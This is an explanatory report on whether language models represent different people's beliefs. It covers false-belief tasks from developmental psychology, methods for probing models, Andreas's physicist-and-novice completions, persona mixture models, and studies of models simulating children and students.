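# Whether language models represent what different people in a scene believe

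## False beliefs and how language models are tested for them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from those states. Psychologists have studied it in apes and young children since the late 1970s, often through scenes in which someone ends up with a false belief, one that does not match the facts of the scene. For example, a girl thinks her chocolate is where she left it, although someone has since moved it. Researchers now give written versions of these scenes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can attribute different expectations to different people in a scene, such as a physicist and a novice watching the same demonstration. Whether this shows that the model represents what each person believes depends a good deal on how the tests work.

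### Why the belief has to be false

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to people. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person with a practical problem, such as an unplugged heater, and had her choose between photographs, one of which showed the solution. She usually chose correctly. But several philosophers replied in the same volume of the journal that a chimpanzee could do this without thinking about what the person believes.

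*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates an argument for using false beliefs to test whether someone attributes beliefs to others, and credits it to Dennett's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), among others. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry man is looking for food. An observer may expect him to look in the basket because she thinks he believes the chocolate is there, or just because she knows it is there and that hungry people go where the food is. We can't tell from her prediction which reasoning she used, since both lead to the same one. They lead to different predictions only when the man is mistaken, because he then believes the chocolate is somewhere it isn't.

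In another reply, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) proposed varying what evidence the chimpanzee sees the other person get. For example, she could watch someone turn a key while the other person is not looking, or sneak a box away behind a screen. If she still predicted his actions correctly after many such changes, explaining her predictions purely in terms of behaviour would become very complex, while explaining them in terms of his beliefs would stay simple. Bennett added that predicting an action from a belief also requires knowing what the person wants. A man who thinks the chocolate is in the basket goes to the basket only if he wants chocolate.

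### The tasks

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children. The child watches a boy, Maxi, put his chocolate in a blue cupboard and go out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there.

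PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reproduces the study's abstract, including the results. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds got both of two such stories right, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly could still recall the original location about four times in five. Wimmer and Perner also continued the stories by having the character try to mislead a rival or help a friend. To mislead the rival, Maxi will name the green cupboard, which is actually the correct location. Children who had answered the search question correctly got this right 85% of the time, so they could use the character's belief to make a new prediction.

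The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith made in 1985 and which is simple enough for children with autism to take. Sally puts her chocolate in a basket and leaves. Anne takes it out and puts it in a box. Sally returns, and the child has to say where she will look for it. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where Sally put it, to check that the child followed the story. Maxi and Sally-Anne are both moved-object tasks, in which an object changes place while a character is away.

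Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at about four. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children answered correctly 50% of the time at about 44 months. From 48 months they did better than chance. At 41 months and younger they did worse than chance because they consistently named the place where the object really was, rather than guessing.

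A mislabelled-container task tests false belief without moving an object. A child sees a crayon box, says it must contain crayons, and opens it to find candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. In another form, the experimenter asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it. Young children get their own past belief wrong as often as they get Mary's. Wellman and colleagues found this task about as hard as the moved-object task.

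Both tasks concern a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. Suppose that Sally, on her way out, sees through the window that Anne is moving the chocolate, and Anne does not notice her. Anne will think that Sally will look in the basket, although Sally knows the chocolate has been moved. *“John thinks that Mary thinks that…” attribution of second-order beliefs* studies such questions in children aged 5 to 10. Children usually start to answer them correctly at around six or seven. Longer chains are possible, but Premack and Woodruff put the limit of what people can comfortably follow at about four steps.

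Someone who always names the old location will pass any false-belief story, so the test also needs a true-belief control, a matched version in which the character knows the facts. For example, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate to the box, so the right answer is the box.

| Rule for answering | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the object is now | wrong | right |
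| Name the place where the object was first | right | wrong |
| Name the place that the story mentions last | depends on the wording | depends on the wording |
| Follow what Sally has seen | right | right |

Clinical researchers take the same precaution. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a wordless test, tried on brain-damaged patients, that includes four true-belief trials alongside eight false-belief ones. Without the true-belief trials, a patient could succeed by always choosing the box opposite the one that a woman on the screen points at. In work on language models, a true-belief story can also check comprehension, as it does in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), because a model that fails even that story may simply not have followed it.

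Around the age when children start to pass false-belief tasks, many start to fail some true-belief controls. William Fabricius thinks that these children do not yet reason about beliefs and instead assume that anyone who has had an uninterrupted view will act successfully and anyone who has not will make a mistake. This rule gives the right answer in the Sally-Anne task but the wrong one if Sally steps out and still knows where the chocolate is when she returns. The rival explanation is that the control question confuses children because its answer is so obvious.

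Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks*, tested the two explanations against each other. In the most telling condition, one story had two characters, one of them right and the other wrong. A child who goes by the facts alone gets only the true-belief question right, and a child who uses Fabricius's rule gets only the false-belief question right, so a scene with two people who disagree is harder to pass by accident than a scene with one. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, report that among children who had already passed a separate false-belief task, every age group answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly. They concede that the analysis was formally exploratory, and that children who understand beliefs may still fall back on the cruder rule at times.

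Psychologists also dispute what the false-belief task measures in people. Bloom and German argue that it requires much besides theory of mind, because a child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that uses an outdated photograph instead of a mistaken person, so their difficulty may not be only with beliefs. Children who fail the task can still be sensitive to what others know. Two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and gestured towards it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Wellman and colleagues are less sceptical of the task, because easier versions raised scores at all ages but children still shifted from wrong to right answers as they got older.

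Bloom and German argue that failing a false-belief task is not very informative but passing is, so it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. We can't safely assume the same about language models, because the story of Sally and Anne may appear many times in their training text.

### What a language model is, and two ways to question it

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For every token in its vocabulary the model then returns the probability that this token comes next, given everything before it:

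P(next token | all the tokens so far)

To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Anything the model computes about Sally and Anne can therefore affect the text only by changing these probabilities.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of requests and good responses, often with human ratings as well. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

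One way to test a model is to stop the story just before the crucial word and compare two completions. Take a story in which John puts a book in a box and someone moves it to a basket, ending "John thinks the book is in the". The experimenter reads off the probabilities of "box" and "basket" and computes the log odds:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

If "box" has probability 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Positive log odds mean that the model gives the old location, the box, a higher probability, which is right if John was away and wrong if he watched. When a word consists of several tokens, the experimenter adds up their log probabilities. A model can be sensitive to John's absence without being accurate in both versions. For example, if the log odds are 2.0 in the false-belief version and 0.5 in the true-belief version, his absence made a difference,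 but the box is still more probable in both, which is wrong in the true-belief version.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this method with 192 passages, made from 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether John saw the move, in the final sentence ("John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the"), in which location the story mentions first, and in which it mentions last. The last two variations are meant to detect a model that merely repeats a prominent place. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same design. Of 613 people who each completed one of these passages, about 83% named the right place.

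The other way is to ask the model, "Where does John think the book is?" This works even when a company does not disclose its model's probabilities, and it lets a reasoning model write out its steps, which a comparison of completions straight after the story does not. But the model must also understand the question and answer in the expected form. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a base model may fail at that and still give the right word the higher probability. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which method and what kind of model produced it.

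### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether models "have" theory of mind often run together three questions that need different experiments.

To test whether a model's answers vary with what a character knows, an experimenter changes whether Maxi saw the move and keeps the rest of the story as similar as possible. This works on any model, including one whose inner workings are secret. But a model can also produce the right pattern of answers from a memorised story or from a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without tracking anyone's belief. Altered stories rule out some of these explanations, though the evidence remains indirect.

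**Does an internal state represent the belief and affect the answer?** Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read from them where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, and that a model may never use the information a probe finds. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can perform an interchange intervention, copying some activations from a story in which Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the green cupboard into a story in which he thinks it is in the blue one. If the answer changes from blue to green, the copied activations probably help to produce it. Both methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so most of this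 work concerns small models and narrow tasks.

**Does the model use the belief to predict action?** In tests with children, Wellman and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the experimenter asked what a character would think, say or do. The same may not be true of language models. A model could correctly state that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket and then predict that she will open the box. Adapting to a partner is a further step. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinction between predicting what someone will do ("literal" theory of mind) and adjusting one's own behaviour to that person ("functional" theory of mind), and most existing tests measure only the literal kind.

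## The physicist and the novice

The physicist and the novice come from *Language Models as Agent Models*, a December 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. He thinks a model can infer some of a writer's beliefs and goals from the writing, because they help to predict what the writer will say next. He disagreed with researchers who had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn how language relates to what people believe and want, because the text contains no direct record of its writers' states of mind.

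### What the model wrote

Andreas took his examples from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. He wrote the start of a story and had the model continue it by always taking the most probable next token.

In one story, Pat watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat correctly predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the story instead says that Pat has never seen this demonstration before, the model writes that Pat predicts the bowling ball will land first. It then adds that this is incorrect, because a vacuum chamber has no air resistance and both objects will therefore fall at the same rate.

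So the second text contains two views of the same event, Pat's and the narrator's, and only Pat's is wrong. Pat's mistake therefore probably did not come from the model's ignorance of the physics. Andreas also notes that the standard demonstration uses a feather, so the model had to generalise a little, though a leaf is not very different.

In another story, Lou leaves a lunchbox in the freezer at work, and Syd, who forgot to pack lunch, eats Lou's. Syd then refills the box with food from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. Andreas counts this as some success in relating beliefs to plans, since Syd changes the box to control what Lou will believe. The plan is not very good, though, because Lou would probably remember what was in the box, and the swap would fool someone only if they checked no more than whether the box was full.

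The same model could also be incoherent. In one sample, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then remembers that she always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas attributes such errors to a failure to model the author, because nobody with coherent beliefs would write this.

### From beliefs to text

Andreas makes two claims, which he labels C1 and C2. C1 is that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. C2 is that these representations affect what the model writes. C1 could be true without C2, since a model may not use everything a probe can find in it.

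To make the claims more precise, he uses the belief-desire-intention model, which he takes from Michael Bratman's work of 1987. The world is in one of many possible states. An agent has a belief B, which is a probability distribution over those states, and desires D, which rank or weight possible future states. From these the agent forms an intention I, which leads to an action. When the action is speaking or writing, the result is an utterance U. Andreas describes the origin of a body of text in three steps, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

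(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

In words, a population supplies someone with certain beliefs and desires, that person forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. Only the words end up in the training data. The model learns a smoothed version of their overall distribution, which we get by summing over everything it never sees:

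p(U) = Σ p_agent(B, D) × p_intention(I | B, D) × p_utterance(U | I)

A model that ignored B, D and I would often predict badly. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people believe rutabagas are sentient, so a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who does would be likely to believe.

Andreas also suggests how to tell beliefs from desires inside a system. A belief is a part of the system's state that depends strongly on what the agent has observed. A desire affects the agent's actions but does not depend on those observations. By these definitions, seeing the demonstration should change Pat's beliefs but not Pat's desires.

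### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas first tested the idea in a very small artificial world. An encyclopedia has three types of authors in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article is a list of propositions that its single author believes. The encyclopedia as a whole may therefore contradict itself even where individual articles are coherent.

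He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no indication of who had written them, and used them to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. When the trained network generated new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. If the network had learned only how common each proposition is, it would have mixed the two sets in almost every article.

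A linear probe identified the author type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. That is probably about as accurate as a probe could be. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance (2 × ½⁵) of drawing the first five propositions from the same set. Those articles would look exactly like an A-type or B-type author's, so even an ideal reader would get them wrong. They make up 1 in 48 of all articles, so the ideal reader would score 97.9%.

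The probe result supports C1 in this small world. To test C2, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type.

This shows that a network can learn to infer who is writing just by learning to predict text. But the encyclopedia has no characters, and its A-type authors never describe what B-type authors believe. The story about Pat requires something like that kind of description.

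### Evidence from models of real text

For real text, Andreas relies on other experiments. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single number in its internal state tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The number predicted ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. Fixing it at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas treats this as a simple communicative intention.

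Andreas's evidence about beliefs comes from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied two models, BART and T5, on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers and on transcripts of a text adventure game. They trained a linear probe to read off the state of each object, such as what a beaker contains at the end of the instructions, even where the text does not state it directly. For T5, the probe recovered the full state of 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the objects in the game. Andreas's "up to 97%" refers to the game, where always guessing an object's most common state scores 81.8%. The probe got every object in a scene right much less often, in 14.3% of the beaker texts and 53.8% of the game texts.

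Li and colleagues also performed an interchange intervention. They took one text in which someone empties the first beaker and another in which someone empties the second, and copied the model's representation of the second beaker from the second text into the first. After this edit, the model should represent both beakers as empty. The share of next instructions consistent with both beakers being empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. Andreas writes that the edited models "never" poured from a beaker edited to be empty, which is too strong, since about a quarter of T5's instructions and two fifths of BART's did not fit the edited scene. The effect is still large, and it supports C2.

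But nobody in these experiments is mistaken about the beakers. Andreas uses "belief" here to mean the model's record of the facts of the scene, so the results can't show that a model keeps a character's belief separate from those facts. The game comes a little closer to showing this, because the probe could distinguish facts the player has not yet discovered from facts known to be false. However, the reader of the transcript discovers everything at the same moment as the player. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues later ran causal tests on stories in which two characters may be unaware of each other's actions (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

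On desires, Andreas cites *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The default prompt gave GPT-3 some ordinary trivia questions with answers. A "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who was told to research each one carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A "harmful" prompt gave examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

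Andreas reports that the share of true answers was roughly 38% with the default prompt, 58% with the helpful one and under 20% with the harmful one. The results that Lin and colleagues published for the largest GPT-3 model give a lower figure for the default prompt:

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
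| Harmful (conspiracy theorist) | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

By these figures, the helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, a bigger effect than Andreas describes. But most of the gain came from declining to answer, because "I have no comment" counts as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points.

The model does not seem to have declined questions at random. If it had, its rate of true and informative answers would have fallen to about 12%, but it was 21.4%. The harmful prompt gives cleaner evidence in one respect, since it reduced true answers without changing how often the model's answers were informative. The helpful prompt introduces both a professor and an explicit instruction, so we can't tell how much of its effect depends on who is supposed to be answering.

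Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) followed up on this idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* by training a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on equations written by various agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For an operation on 3 and 2, a truthful agent might write 5 and an untruthful agent might write 1. The equations named the agent, and some agents were mostly truthful across all operators.

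Linear probes could read both the true answer (92% to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79% to 96%) from the network's activations just before it answered, whichever type of agent the equation named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at 24% to 48%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects the one that matches the agent. If larger models worked the same way, "same rate" and "ball first" might both be available inside the model, and the description of Pat would determine which one it gave. But this network had only four layers and received the agent's name as a token, and probes alone do not show how it selected an answer.

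### Prediction as a mixture over people

We can put numbers on the idea that a description changes which kind of person the model predicts. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, follow Andreas in treating the text of many authors as a mixture. For a context c, a next utterance u and a hidden state z of the speaker, which includes beliefs, emotions and goals, they write:

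p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

This is the average of what each possible speaker would say, weighted by how probable that speaker is in the context. Suppose there are only two kinds of people. Experts say "same rate" with probability 0.95 and novices with probability 0.2. If q is the probability that the person is an expert, then:

P("same rate") = 0.95q + 0.2(1 − q)

If q is 0.1, the probability of "same rate" is 0.095 + 0.18 = 0.275. If the description raises q to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. The description changes how much weight the model gives to the expert and the novice, but not its knowledge of what each would say. If "ball first" is the only other answer, the log odds of "same rate" rise from about −1.0 to 1.9.

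Moving q that far takes strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the description has to be 81 times as probable for an expert as for a novice, because the odds that the person is an expert rise from 1:9 to 9:1. The words "who is a physicist" could easily be strong enough evidence. "Who has never seen this demonstration before" is much weaker evidence about expertise, because plenty of physicists haven't seen it either.

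Fitting the formula to one answer is not evidence for it by itself, because some value of q matches any probability between 0.2 and 0.95, whatever actually produced it. The formula becomes testable when the same q has to predict other answers. If experts give the right answer to another physics question with probability 0.9 and novices with probability 0.3, a description that sets q to 0.9 should produce a probability of 0.84 on that question. If the measured probability were 0.36, which corresponds to a q of 0.1, the description would not be selecting a kind of person who is consistent across questions.

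The mixture also describes base models better than chatbots. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on human conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, whereas the tuned models predicted their own replies much better than human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning gives a model one consistent voice that depends little on the context. Andreas's model was instruction-tuned and still gave Pat two different predictions. These findings may be compatible, because a narrator with one consistent voice can still describe characters who disagree.

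### Whose belief it is

In the encyclopedia example, there is no answer to whether the network as a whole believes a proposition that only A-type authors accept, because it generates the proposition in some articles and not in others. Andreas says that we should likewise not expect a language model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to encode, as a whole, a belief about any proposition, because "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context." On this view, the expectation that the ball will land first belongs to Pat, and the correction belongs to the narrator.

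Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) hold a similar view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They distinguish the simulator, which is the base model together with the procedure for sampling text from it, from the characters it simulates. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. For example, suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and his co-authors would describe the model as playing someone well informed in 2018, who would believe this, rather than as believing it itself.

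They also think that the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it with each new sentence, rather than settling on one character in advance. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, but if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Andreas makes much the same point when he says that information about the speaker enters a text gradually, as the model samples each token.

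Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play as a way of describing a model's behaviour, and explicitly take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally. C1 and C2 are claims about internal representations, so an experiment could refute them without affecting the role-play account. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote about base models, and warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after further training.

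*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, extends this view to trained assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In a story completed by the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model, a more recent counterpart to the Pat example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. According to Marks and colleagues, writing this requires modeling Linda, David and the story's implicit author. However, this is only one completion, and what Linda doesn't know is explicit in the story.

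If assistants mostly play one character, their answers might be coherent enough for us to say they have beliefs after all. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

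These findings mean that Andreas's point about models as a whole may not carry over to today's assistants. They do not refute him, because his argument concerned models that imitate many authors. Smolin and Wilder varied the question and the stakes but did not ask the model to speak for different people. They also leave open whether the belief belongs to the model, to one conversation or to a persona.

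### What the two completions leave open

Andreas claims only that the experiments he reviews, all in English, found limited aspects of belief, desire and intention that were useful for specific tasks. He also gives three reasons why models might fail. Training data doesn't label authors' states of mind, a whole set of human beliefs would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models could then read at once, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't in general plan the way a search algorithm does. Some of this is now out of date because reasoning models can write out many intermediate steps.

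The stories about Pat are weaker evidence than the experiments. There are only two completions, and because Andreas always took the most probable token, they do not show how much the model's probabilities differed between the two versions. In the mixture above, "same rate" becomes the more probable answer when q passes 0.4, so a description that moved q from 0.39 to 0.41 would reverse Pat's prediction while barely changing the model's probabilities.

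Other explanations don't involve Pat's beliefs. The word "physicist" may make textbook phrases such as "fall at the same rate" more probable. The words "has never seen this demonstration before" suggest that a surprise is coming, and popular science writing often states a misconception and then corrects it. A model that had learned this pattern could have produced the second completion, including the correction, without working out what Pat would expect.

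And Pat is not the author. The formulas above explain how a writer's beliefs lead to a writer's words, but a story has a further step. A writer who knows physics will give a novice the wrong prediction on purpose, while a writer who doesn't may give even a physicist the wrong one. If a is the author and b is what the character believes, the prediction becomes:

P(word | text) = Σ P(a | text) × P(b | a, text) × P(word | a, b, text)

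where the sum runs over authors and beliefs. C1 covers both the author and the characters, but the encyclopedia, the reviews and TruthfulQA only provide evidence about authors.

A better experiment would vary Pat's expertise and Pat's experience separately. In Andreas's versions, one says that Pat is a physicist and nothing about what Pat has seen before, and the other says that Pat has never seen the demonstration and nothing about Pat's training. Crossing the two gives four versions of Pat. A physicist can work out the answer without having seen the demonstration, and a novice who has seen it knows what happened last time, so only the novice who has not seen it should get it wrong. The table shows whether Pat would predict the outcome correctly if the model's answer depended on different things:

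| What the answer depends on | Physicist, has seen it | Physicist, has not | Novice, has seen it | Novice, has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physics alone | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| The word "physicist" | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| The words "never seen" | correct | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| What Pat has reason to expect | correct | correct | correct | mistaken |

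Every row except the first is consistent with what Andreas found.

The experiment should also use a physical set-up that is unlikely to appear in the training text, and for which "same rate" is not the answer. For example, a toy fish full of oil floats in a sealed jar of syrup, held to the bottom by a string, and someone pushes the jar forward on a skateboard. The fish swings forwards, because the syrup is denser than the fish and presses harder on it from behind, but many people would expect it to swing backwards, like a passenger in an accelerating car. Two set-ups and four versions of Pat make eight stories. The experimenter would need many such sets, and would compare log odds instead of single completions.

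In every story, the experimenter should also have the model complete a sentence about what really happens. If the model gets this wrong, it doesn't know the physics, and its answer about Pat tells us little. The sentence also helps to show whether the model distinguishes Pat from the author. If describing Pat as a novice only made the model imitate a less knowledgeable writer, its statement about what really happens would become less accurate along with Pat's prediction. If the model distinguishes the two, only Pat's prediction should change.

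Even the right pattern across all four versions of Pat would not be conclusive, because two word associations could produce it. Suppose the log odds of the correct prediction start at −1, and "physicist" and "has seen it" each add 2. The four versions then get 3, 1, 1 and −1, which matches the last row of the table. To rule this out, the experimenter could keep the words and change what they imply. Pat could be a novice whose sister is a physicist. Or Pat could have seen the demonstration on a day when air had leaked into the chamber and the ball landed first. A novice who saw that and doesn't know about the leak should expect the ball to land first again, whereas a physicist should still expect a tie in a proper vacuum. Researchers have since tested simulated expertise on many more questions than these two.

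## When the model knows better than the person described

In the stories about Pat, the physicist's prediction is easier for a model to write than the novice's because it agrees with the facts. The model can write it from the physics it has learned, without representing what physicists believe. To write the novice's prediction, the model has to produce the particular wrong answer that a novice would give instead of the right one.

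People find this hard too. Someone who knows a fact tends to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. For example, a teacher who finds an exercise easy may not see why it confuses a ten-year-old. Three-year-olds who expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is may be making a more extreme version of the same mistake. *Mechanist* (2026) compares one failure of language models to "egocentric interference" in people, where someone's own knowledge overrides another person's belief.

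A simulated novice can also be too ignorant. Someone who expects the bowling ball to land first still knows the leaf will fall. So a simulated novice should make about as many mistakes as real novices do, on the same questions and with the same wrong answers, not just more mistakes than a simulated expert.

The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, makes part of this precise. If θ is a student's ability and β is the difficulty of a question, then:

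P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Lowering ability (θ) from 3 to 0 reduces the chance of a right answer from 99% to 88% on an easy question (difficulty β = −2), but from 73% to 12% on a hard one (β = 2). A model that made mistakes at random would not show this pattern, even if it made the right number of them. The formula does not predict which wrong answer a student gives, so a simulated student could fit it perfectly without having any real student's misconceptions.

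### Experts and children in older models

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave models prompts containing the words "If you were a", followed by a description such as an age or occupation. On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Vicuna-13B, an early open model, scored highest when the prompt named an expert in the question's subject, lower for experts in related subjects, and lowest for experts in unrelated fields. But they did not compare the model's wrong answers with those of real non-experts, so the result shows only that the number of errors changed.

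They also had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car, removed the cars' names, and tested whether an image classifier could match each description to pictures of the right car. It succeeded about 4% of the time when ChatGPT answered as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it answered as a 20-year-old. This test measures how much a simulated child leaves out and doesn't involve any false beliefs.

In another experiment, Vicuna simulated players of different ages in a ten-round gambling game, where it had to discover the average payoffs of two options. Up to age 20, older simulated players earned more and explored less. From 20 to 60, age had no significant effect on earnings. Both trends match published findings about human development, though Salewski and colleagues did not have children play the same game.

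Vicuna described cars better when prompted to answer as a Black person, whereas ChatGPT described them better as a white person. Race is not evidence of how much someone knows about cars, so a persona can evidently also change a model's accuracy through stereotypes or other associations.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, gave false-belief tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while the models played children aged one to six. In 1,296 conversations, a parent either acted out the Maxi story or showed the child a candy box with pencils inside. In this version of the story, Maxi's mother moves the chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer. Three-year-olds often say, wrongly, that Maxi will look in the drawer, so a model playing a three-year-old accurately should often give the same wrong answer.

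Older simulated children generally gave more correct answers and used more complex language, as real children do. However, GPT-4 often answered the Maxi question correctly even when it was playing a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which imitates baby talk but names the correct place. Another simulated child, aged two, said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note explaining that a two-year-old doesn't yet understand that other people have different beliefs and would therefore name the place where the chocolate was last left. That place is the drawer, so the model gave the child an older child's answer even though it could describe the mistake a two-year-old would make.

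Milička and colleagues conclude that models can play down their abilities to fit a persona. They see GPT-4's excessive accuracy as a distortion, perhaps from its later training, rather than as a general inability to do this. GPT-4 did best when the prompt first asked it to explain how children's theory of mind develops, while GPT-3.5 did best when the prompt included either a plain statement of the child's age or about a hundred lines of a real child's conversation. Milička and colleagues consider it plausible that both tests were in the training data. If so, the data may also have included the age at which children usually pass them, which would give the models a big advantage they wouldn't have with most other questions.

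### Simulated students and real ones

More recent studies use questions that real students have answered. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected nearly 72,000 answers to reading comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old who may not always answer correctly. The pupils they used for comparison got 68.7% of the questions right. All six models scored at least 95%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash at 98.5%. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, but its distribution of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian did not solve the problem.

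The instruction may partly explain the near-perfect scores. If 69% of pupils get a question right, the right answer is the most common one, and a model that always gives the most common answer will score 100%. To imitate pupils as a group, it would have to answer correctly only 69% of the time. So a near-perfect score doesn't by itself show that a model misjudges what children find difficult.

A more direct approach is to ask the model how difficult each question is. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 models and about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a college admission test. They compared the models' difficulty rankings with rankings based on real test-takers. The correlation averaged 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.41 for SAT maths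 and only 0.13 for medicine. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and GPT-5 scored 0.34. The more advanced models tended to overestimate the students. Including the correct answers in the prompts may have made this worse, since people also tend to find a question easier once they have seen the answer.

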